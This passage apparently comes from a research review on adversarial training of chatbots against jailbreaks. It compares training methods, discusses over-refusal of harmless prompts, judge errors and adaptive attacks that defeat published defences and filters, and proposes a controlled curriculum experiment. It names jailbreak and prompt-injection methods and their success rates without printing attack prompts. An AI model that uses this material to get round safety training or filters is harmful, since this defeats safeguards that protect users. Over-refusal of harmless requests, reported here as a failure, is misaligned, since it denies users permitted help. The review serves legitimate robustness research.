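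No single test would have revealed all the damage. The latent version of Zephyr trained on harmless conversations scored below chance on MMLU, yet its written replies were as good as those of the MixAT model. It may have lost the ability to handle the exam's format more than the knowledge itself. The latent Llama 3 model answered all 40 blunt harmless requests but refused more than a third of XSTest's prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues tested over-refusal with harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones, and models trained this way answered 99.8% of them. These requests evidently caused fewer refusals than XSTest's dangerous-looking prompts.

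The XSTest figures also vary greatly by chance. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr that differed only in random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the prompts, while their average scores on the three knowledge benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of each other. A ten-point difference on XSTest between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the methods.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the main version of their method on four other base models. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

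| Base model | MMLU | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Blunt harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |

Open-ended quality fell on every model, usually by a larger proportion than MMLU, while only Phi-3-mini began refusing many of the blunt requests.

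Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B help separate the effect of the attacks from that of fine-tuning. Refusal training without attacks left the MMLU score at 63.9%, compared with 63.8% for the original model. Adding the embedding and hidden-layer attacks lowered it to 61.3%. MT-Bench scores hardly changed in either case.

The suffix-length experiments used AlpacaEval to test chatbots trained on real GCG suffixes. Win rates fell substantially but stayed close to or above 50% for all five base models. On the same kind of test, Fu and Wang measured 77% to 91% for Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 before any adversarial training.

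### Limited capacity or drift

Mądry and colleagues found that a small image classifier trained on strong attacks could end up predicting the same class for every image, while a larger one learned to classify them. If network capacity were also the main constraint on chatbots, larger models should lose less general capability from adversarial training.

The results in *MixAT* don't show that pattern. MixAT training lowered MMLU scores by 0.4 points on Zephyr 7B, 1.7 on Llama 3 8B, 2.1 on Qwen2.5 14B and 0.4 on Qwen2.5 32B. Over-refusal was severe even on the largest model, which answered 98.8% of XSTest's prompts before training and 47.2% afterwards. A model with 32 billion parameters presumably has enough capacity to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones, so the training data or the loss function is a more likely cause than model size.

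Drift from the original model fits the evidence better. The *MixAT* team demonstrated this by changing the strength of a finished LoRA adapter. If W₀ is an original weight matrix and AB is the correction learned in training, the adjusted matrix is

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

Setting λ to 0 restores the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. As λ rose from 0 to 1.5, attacks succeeded less often and general capability gradually declined. Above 1, the models lost much of their usefulness because they refused too many harmless requests. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

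### Harmless data, penalties and small adapters

The most common remedy is to mix ordinary conversations into training. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 and continuous adversarial training both use seven ordinary examples from the UltraChat dataset for every harmful one. R2D2 still refused most of XSTest, so a large amount of harmless data isn't enough. The data must also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, or the model can still tell the two apart by style.

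Training on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests may also reduce refusals of harmless ones. In *MixAT*, a Zephyr model trained with embedding attacks on plain harmful requests answered 45.6% of XSTest, compared with 93.6% when the attacks were applied only to rewordings. Plain harmful requests are short, like many XSTest prompts, so a model that never trains on them may be less likely to mistake XSTest prompts for harmful requests. But results for mixtures of plain and reworded requests varied erratically, from 86.4% with 80% rewordings to 53.6% with 90%, and the model trained only on rewordings answered 7.5% of plain harmful requests.

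Harmless data can change a model's style, since the model learns to imitate the replies in the dataset. Training on rewordings and UltraChat, with no embedding attack, lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 73.3 to 58.6. Its MMLU score barely changed, and it still answered all 40 blunt harmless requests, so needless refusals are unlikely to explain most of the drop. UltraChat's replies came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, and copying them may have made Llama 3's answers worse.

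Penalising departures from the original model avoids this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the original and trained versions of Llama 3 on the same harmless conversations and penalised the KL divergence between their predictions for each token. This preserves the model's original behaviour instead of training it to imitate the dataset. TRADES also compares two outputs, but both come from the same classifier, one for a clean input and one for an attacked input, so its penalty encourages robustness rather than the preservation of earlier behaviour.

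Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked better than training on the conversations directly. The Zephyr results in *MixAT* also favor the penalty on capability, with an MMLU score of 55.4% with it and 22.9% without it. However, GCG succeeded 45% of the time against the model with the penalty and 20% against the model without it, so the penalty may also have limited useful changes.

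The second version of continuous adversarial training also ties the model to its original behaviour, but its results depended on the base model. Phi-3-mini answered 90% of the blunt harmless requests with this version, up from 65% with the main one, while Mistral answered about 64%, down from 100%.

LoRA limits the form of the update, but the model's behaviour can still change a lot. Every continuous and latent model in the comparison used adapters, and several refused about half of XSTest or more. An adapter's practical advantage is that a developer can weaken it afterwards without retraining.

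### Regularising the embedding matrix

In April 2026, Fu and Wang proposed a remedy based on their theory of continuous adversarial training. Their bound on a simplified model's error gets worse when its embedding matrix has very large or very small singular values. They therefore added a penalty for uneven singular values to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{continuous}}(\theta,\alpha)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i(W^E)-\bar\sigma(W^E)\big)^2$$

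W^E is the embedding matrix, σᵢ is one of its d singular values and σ̄ is their mean. For example, singular values of 1, 2 and 3 would give a sum of 2, while three equal values would give zero. β weights this penalty, and α weights the adversarial part of the usual loss. The extra calculation added about 90 to 200 seconds to runs that otherwise took 6 to 17 minutes.

Fu and Wang measured capability by AlpacaEval win rate and robustness by GCG's average success rate over five replies:

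| Base model | Win rate, original | Win rate, continuous | Win rate, with regulariser | GCG, continuous | GCG, with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
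| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

Fu and Wang conclude that the regulariser gives a better trade-off, but it did not improve both capability and robustness on any of the six models. Vicuna and Mistral regained capability but became slightly more vulnerable to GCG, while the other four became more robust but less capable. The trade-off was favourable on Vicuna, where the win rate rose by 28 points, and on Llama 2, where GCG's success rate fell by 8 points and the win rate by less than 2. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell by 16 points and GCG's success rate by only one. Even on Vicuna, the success rate of the rewording attack PAIR rose from 7.8% to 16.0%.

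Fu and Wang also changed α, the weight on the adversarial loss, from 0.5 in ordinary continuous adversarial training to 0.1 in the version with the regulariser. The smaller weight could preserve capability by itself, and they do not report a run that uses an α of 0.1 without the regulariser.

As β rose from 0.2 to 1, Vicuna's win rate varied between 57% and 70% and GCG's success rate between 12% and 30%, with no steady trend in either. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels out changes in β by normalising gradients. But AdamW normalises the combined gradient, so the balance between the loss terms should still matter unless one dominates. The results could equally mean that the regulariser has little effect.

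### What a curriculum could add

A curriculum could preserve capability just by reducing the model's total exposure to attacks. Some evidence from chatbots supports this. *MixAT* compares two and five epochs of continuous adversarial training on Zephyr. The shorter run scored 56.2% on MMLU and 57.4 on MT-Bench, compared with 54.5% and 53.7 for the longer one, and GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time against both. But the shorter run didn't reduce over-refusal, and it also used a smaller amount of harmless data, so the reduced exposure to attacks may not explain the whole difference.

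Xhonneux and colleagues compared training with and without attacks more directly, using the second version of their method. On Gemma, training without attacks raised the ARC-Easy score by 9.4 points, while training with them lowered it by 2.6. On Phi-3-mini, the model trained with attacks did better on all three knowledge benchmarks. Reducing exposure to attacks may therefore help some models and not others. Where it helps, a developer could get the benefit without a curriculum, by training for less time or using weaker attacks throughout.

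Weak early attacks might also let a model adapt before the task becomes hard. The good evidence for this comes from pretrained image classifiers trained with a gradually rising radius. The step curriculum affected clean accuracy less consistently, raising it on a small image network and lowering it on a large one. For chatbots, the early collapse into refusal in Lan and colleagues' R2D2 run is only weak evidence, because there was no comparison run with weaker early attacks.

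The most valuable effect would be higher capability at the same level of robustness. A curriculum that makes a chatbot more helpful but easier to attack may only have moved it along the existing trade-off between helpfulness and robustness, as weakening a LoRA adapter does. In some pretrained image networks, however, gradually increasing the perturbation radius improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Staged-Competence lowered attack success on chatbots while over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2%, but it isn't adversarial training.

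Adapter scaling makes it possible to look for this effect in adversarially trained chatbots with fairly little compute. A developer could train one group of models with a curriculum and another without, scale each model's adapter until GCG succeeds equally often against all of them, and then compare their XSTest and MT-Bench scores. Each group would need many runs. If XSTest scores varied as much as they did between the three MixAT seeds, a ten-point difference between the means of two groups of three runs would be no larger than its standard error.

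## Testing with stronger attacks and isolating the effect of the curriculum

Any comparison between a curriculum and ordinary adversarial training depends on the attack success rates measured after training. A low rate can mean that the chatbot is hard to attack, but it can also result from a weak attack, a judge that missed harmful replies, or a test that was too similar to the training. Recent evaluations have found chatbots that resist GCG almost completely but still fail against other attacks.

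### Weak searches and misleading gradients

A standard GCG attack takes 500 steps. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) put the total at 256,000 forward passes through the model for a single request. Some researchers therefore use much shorter searches. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, describes tests with only ten rounds of GCG. A short test can't distinguish a defence that stops the search from one that only slows it down. It could also miss the benefit of a curriculum that ends on long searches, since that benefit should appear mainly against attacks that search at least as long as those used in training.

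Small differences in attack code can also change the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Comparisons between a curriculum and its controls therefore need to use exactly the same attack code.

Training could also make the model's gradients useless to GCG without removing the suffixes that work, much as rounding can hide the gradients of an image classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable in general and recommend searching over the text directly.

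One check is to run a gradient-free attack that also writes suffixes, such as BEAST. Fu and colleagues' Llama 3 models resisted 120-token suffixes from GCG much better than those from BEAST. This gap could come from obstructed gradients or from the models having learned to recognise GCG's particular kind of gibberish. A tester could tell the two apart by measuring whether tokens chosen using the gradient lower the attacker's loss more often than random tokens do. If they don't, the gradient is no longer helping the attack.

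### Errors by the judge

The choice of judge can affect which of two attacks looks stronger. On Llama 3.2 1B, Tan and colleagues measured a 68.7% success rate for GCG with their refusal-phrase check and 39.9% with GPT-4o as the judge. A variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to avoid getting stuck scored 73.6% and 37.8%, so it looked stronger than GCG under the refusal-phrase check but slightly weaker under GPT-4o. Both gaps between the attacks are about as large as the variation between runs, and without human labels we can't tell from this experiment which judge was right.

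*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%, and almost any chatbot would look safe if tested with the judge at the bottom of that range.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the resulting bias. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

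$$\text{measured rate}=\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. In their example, attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless replies from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second.

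False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed, as they do after adversarial training. Suppose the true attack success rates for two chatbots are 10% and 5%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless replies from both. The measured rates are then 36% and 33%, a gap of three points instead of five, and at least three-quarters of the flagged replies from each chatbot are false alarms.

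The judge's error rates may also differ between the two chatbots, because training changes how a chatbot writes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of replies could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. Training every chatbot on the same refusals and ordinary conversations should reduce this problem, but people still need to label a sample of replies from each one.

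*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automatic judges, based on 6,642 replies with human labels. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. These replies were harder than average to judge because people labelled only those that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, the easy cases. None of the chatbots had undergone adversarial training, so the error rates for robust models could be higher or lower.

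The number of attempts affects the result even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, their judge marked at least one reply as harmful. A fair comparison must therefore allow the same number of attempts against every model.

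### Stronger attacks on adversarially trained chatbots

A model can look more robust than it is when it is tested with the attack it was trained on. R2D2 was trained against GCG, which never succeeded against it in *MixAT*'s tests, but a set of persuasive rewordings succeeded for 65% of requests, and at least one attack worked for 77.5%. The results also depended on the requests. The rewording attack PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of the HarmBench requests and 87.5% of the harmful prompts from XSTest. Part of this gap may be because R2D2 tends to refuse commands, while XSTest mostly uses questions. Each figure comes from only 40 prompts.

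In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several trained models with an attack called inpainting. The attacker supplies a harmful answer, and a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, writes requests that might have led to it. The attack requires no gradients from the target chatbot.

Their own defence, distributional adversarial training, generates such requests for training and then shifts their embeddings, as in continuous adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N sends each request many times with small random changes to its characters.

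| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainted requests, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

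Continuous adversarial training does slightly better than the distributional method against GCG alone, but much worse when we count every request on which at least one attack succeeds. By that measure, the attacks broke the continuously trained model on 88% of requests and the distributionally trained model on 36%. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rates were 93% and 18%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to narrow training data. They argue that continuous adversarial training protects a chatbot against requests similar to those it trained on, but not against many other wordings. If they are right, a curriculum that only strengthens the attack on each request will leave most of this weakness in place. Training on sixteen inpainted requests per harmful behaviour instead of one lowered inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%, with no change in the order of training.

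These figures also have weaknesses. The distributional model was trained on inpainted requests, so inpainting is the attack it should resist best. Hu and colleagues also scored replies with StrongREJECT. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the same judge to select replies, and human labellers considered many of them harmless. The 88% may therefore be too high. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the methods, since the same judge scored them all.

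### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In the largest test of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked twelve published defences, choosing an attack to suit each one. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge can't explain the result.

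Three of the twelve defenses trained a model on attacked examples. One was Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. It failed on 100% of HarmBench requests, although GCG had succeeded only 3% of the time against a Circuit Breakers model in Hu and colleagues' tests. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tried, and the success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with stronger ones.

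None of the twelve defences was R2D2 or continuous adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues argue that the three trained defences failed because they learned from fixed or weak attacks. They say that training on new attacks optimised against the current model has produced real robustness on images, though only to the kind of attack used. R2D2 and the continuous methods train in this way, so the results don't directly show how they would fare.

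Data Sentinel, one of the other defences, is a prompt injection detector fine-tuned with a min-max objective. The adaptive attack got past it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. A min-max objective evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that the training didn't cover.

People were even more effective than the automated attacks. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. Some defenders now build adaptive attacks themselves. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a separate attacker model against each combination of model and defence. A curriculum study could likewise train a separate attacker for each of its training schedules.

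### Attacker access and layered defences

A defender could object that few real attackers have this much freedom. Users of a commercial chatbot see only its replies, and the provider can limit their queries or close their accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

*MixAT* provides some evidence that access to the model matters for suffix attacks. In its tests, GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time when it could use the gradients of a continuously trained Zephyr model, but suffixes prepared on the original Zephyr succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Restricting access helps less against attacks that need only the chatbot's replies, such as PAIR or a person trying different wordings. It gives no protection to a model whose weights are public.

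Keeping a defence secret may not help much either. MELON, another of the twelve defences, detects injected instructions by rerunning a task with a hidden dummy prompt. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON works and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

The other objection is that developers rarely rely on training alone. They can add filters that check requests and replies, so an attacker has to defeat several defences at once. Nasr and colleagues got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. They gave the attacker each filter's confidence score, which a real service could hide. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks, although Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

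Limited access and extra filters may make a deployed chatbot safer, but they would also make a curriculum's effect harder to measure. For example, a filter that blocks most attacks would hide any difference between two training schedules. The tester should therefore attack the models with full access and no added filters, then test the complete system separately.

### Four training runs

At least four training runs are needed to isolate the effect of a curriculum. Suppose that training has four stages with equal numbers of attacks, and that the curriculum raises the GCG search from 50 steps to 200:

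| Run | GCG steps per attack | Search compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rising strength | 50, then 100, 150 and 200 | 1 |
| Constant final strength | 200 throughout | 1.6 |
| Constant strength, equal compute | 125 throughout | 1 |
| Random order | 50, 100, 150 and 200, shuffled across batches | 1 |

The rising and random-order runs use the same attack strengths equally often, so a difference between them would come from the order. If they perform equally well but both beat the constant 125-step run, mixing strengths helps in any order. If all three perform equally well, neither mixing nor order matters at this level of compute.

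Comparing the rising run with the constant 200-step run tests whether the curriculum saves compute. If the two are equally robust, the curriculum reaches that robustness with 37.5% less searching. But the constant 125-step run saves the same amount and is simpler, so the rising run would also have to be more robust than that run to justify the curriculum. If the rising run is more robust than the 200-step run, early exposure to strong attacks may be harmful.

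The order of attacks could also matter only because the rising run ends with the strongest ones. A fifth run could test this by shuffling the 50-, 100- and 150-step attacks and then ending with the 200-step attacks. If it performs as well as the rising run, the benefit comes from ending with the strongest attacks, and the gradual increase adds nothing.

The random-order run also needs new attacks generated during training, because saved ones would put it at a disadvantage. When *MixAT* generated all its training attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

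Everything except the schedule of attack strength should stay the same, including the starting model, the harmful requests, the refusals, the number of parameter updates and the share of ordinary conversations in each batch. The learning rate usually falls during training, so a rising schedule would pair the strongest attacks with the smallest updates. Repeating the comparison with a constant learning rate would show whether this affects the results.

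Hu and colleagues provide a useful model for these controls. They gave every model they trained the same number of parameter updates, and they tuned the settings on continuous adversarial training before reusing them for their own method. They also compared models that answered the same share of harmless prompts. In that comparison, 78% of inpainting attacks failed when the training requests were likely to elicit the harmful answer, compared with 39% when they were unlikely to. A curriculum study could instead use adapter scaling to compare capability at equal robustness.

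The same article suggests a version of the experiment that needs less compute. Hu and colleagues set no limit on the radius of their embedding attacks, so only the number of gradient steps limited how far an attack could go. Raising that number during training would make the attacks steadily harder without the compute GCG requires. The final test would still need to use attacks made of real tokens.

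### Prompts and training seeds

Suppose a tester attacks each of two models with 200 prompts, and the attack succeeds on 10% for one model and 5% for the other. If the two samples are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{200}+\frac{0.05\times0.95}{200}}\approx 0.051$$

The difference is five points and the margin of error is about 5.1, so the result is barely compatible with no difference. With 40 prompts per model, as in several of the chatbot experiments, the margin would be about 11.5 points. A tester would need about 430 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

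Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the comparison more precise, because some requests are easier to attack than others whatever the training. The tester then counts the prompts on which the models differ. Let b be the number on which the attack beats only the first model, c the number on which it beats only the second, and n the total. The margin becomes

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

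In the example, the attack succeeds on 20 prompts against one model and 10 against the other. If eight of these prompts are the same, b is 12 and c is 2. The margin then falls to about 3.6 points, which makes the five-point difference statistically significant. If the two sets of successes hardly overlap, pairing does not reduce the margin.

Testing on more prompts can show that two models differ, but not that their training schedules caused the difference. Two runs of the same schedule also differ, because their random seeds change things such as the order of the data. *MixAT* reports GCG success rates of 10%, 12.5% and 7.5% for three runs that differed only in their seed, a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If that is typical, the difference between two schedules' average success rates would have a margin of error of about 5.7 points with three runs per schedule and about 3.6 with five,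 even with unlimited prompts. The random-order runs should also use a new shuffle for each seed, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky order.

Attack success rates also vary between runs. Three runs of PAIR against the same continuously trained Zephyr succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the same 40 requests. Repeating each attack and averaging the results would reduce this noise.

*MixAT* estimates that running GCG on 240 requests would take six days on one A100 processor. At that rate, testing 20 models (four schedules with five seeds each) on 200 requests each would take 100 processor-days. This would cost roughly $3,600 at about $1.50 an hour, the rate implied by *MixAT*'s cost estimates, plus the cost of training.

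### The search for a controlled study

Initial searches found no language-model study with these four runs. A later arXiv search for papers on curricula and GCG since June 2025 returned seven results. None showed the comparison, but only excerpts of six were checked. Another search, for random-order and equal-compute controls, did not run, so such a study may exist.

The closest work is by Kumar and colleagues, who compared easy-to-hard order with random order over three training seeds. They trained without attacks, so their results can't show whether raising the strength of token attacks during training makes a chatbot more robust.
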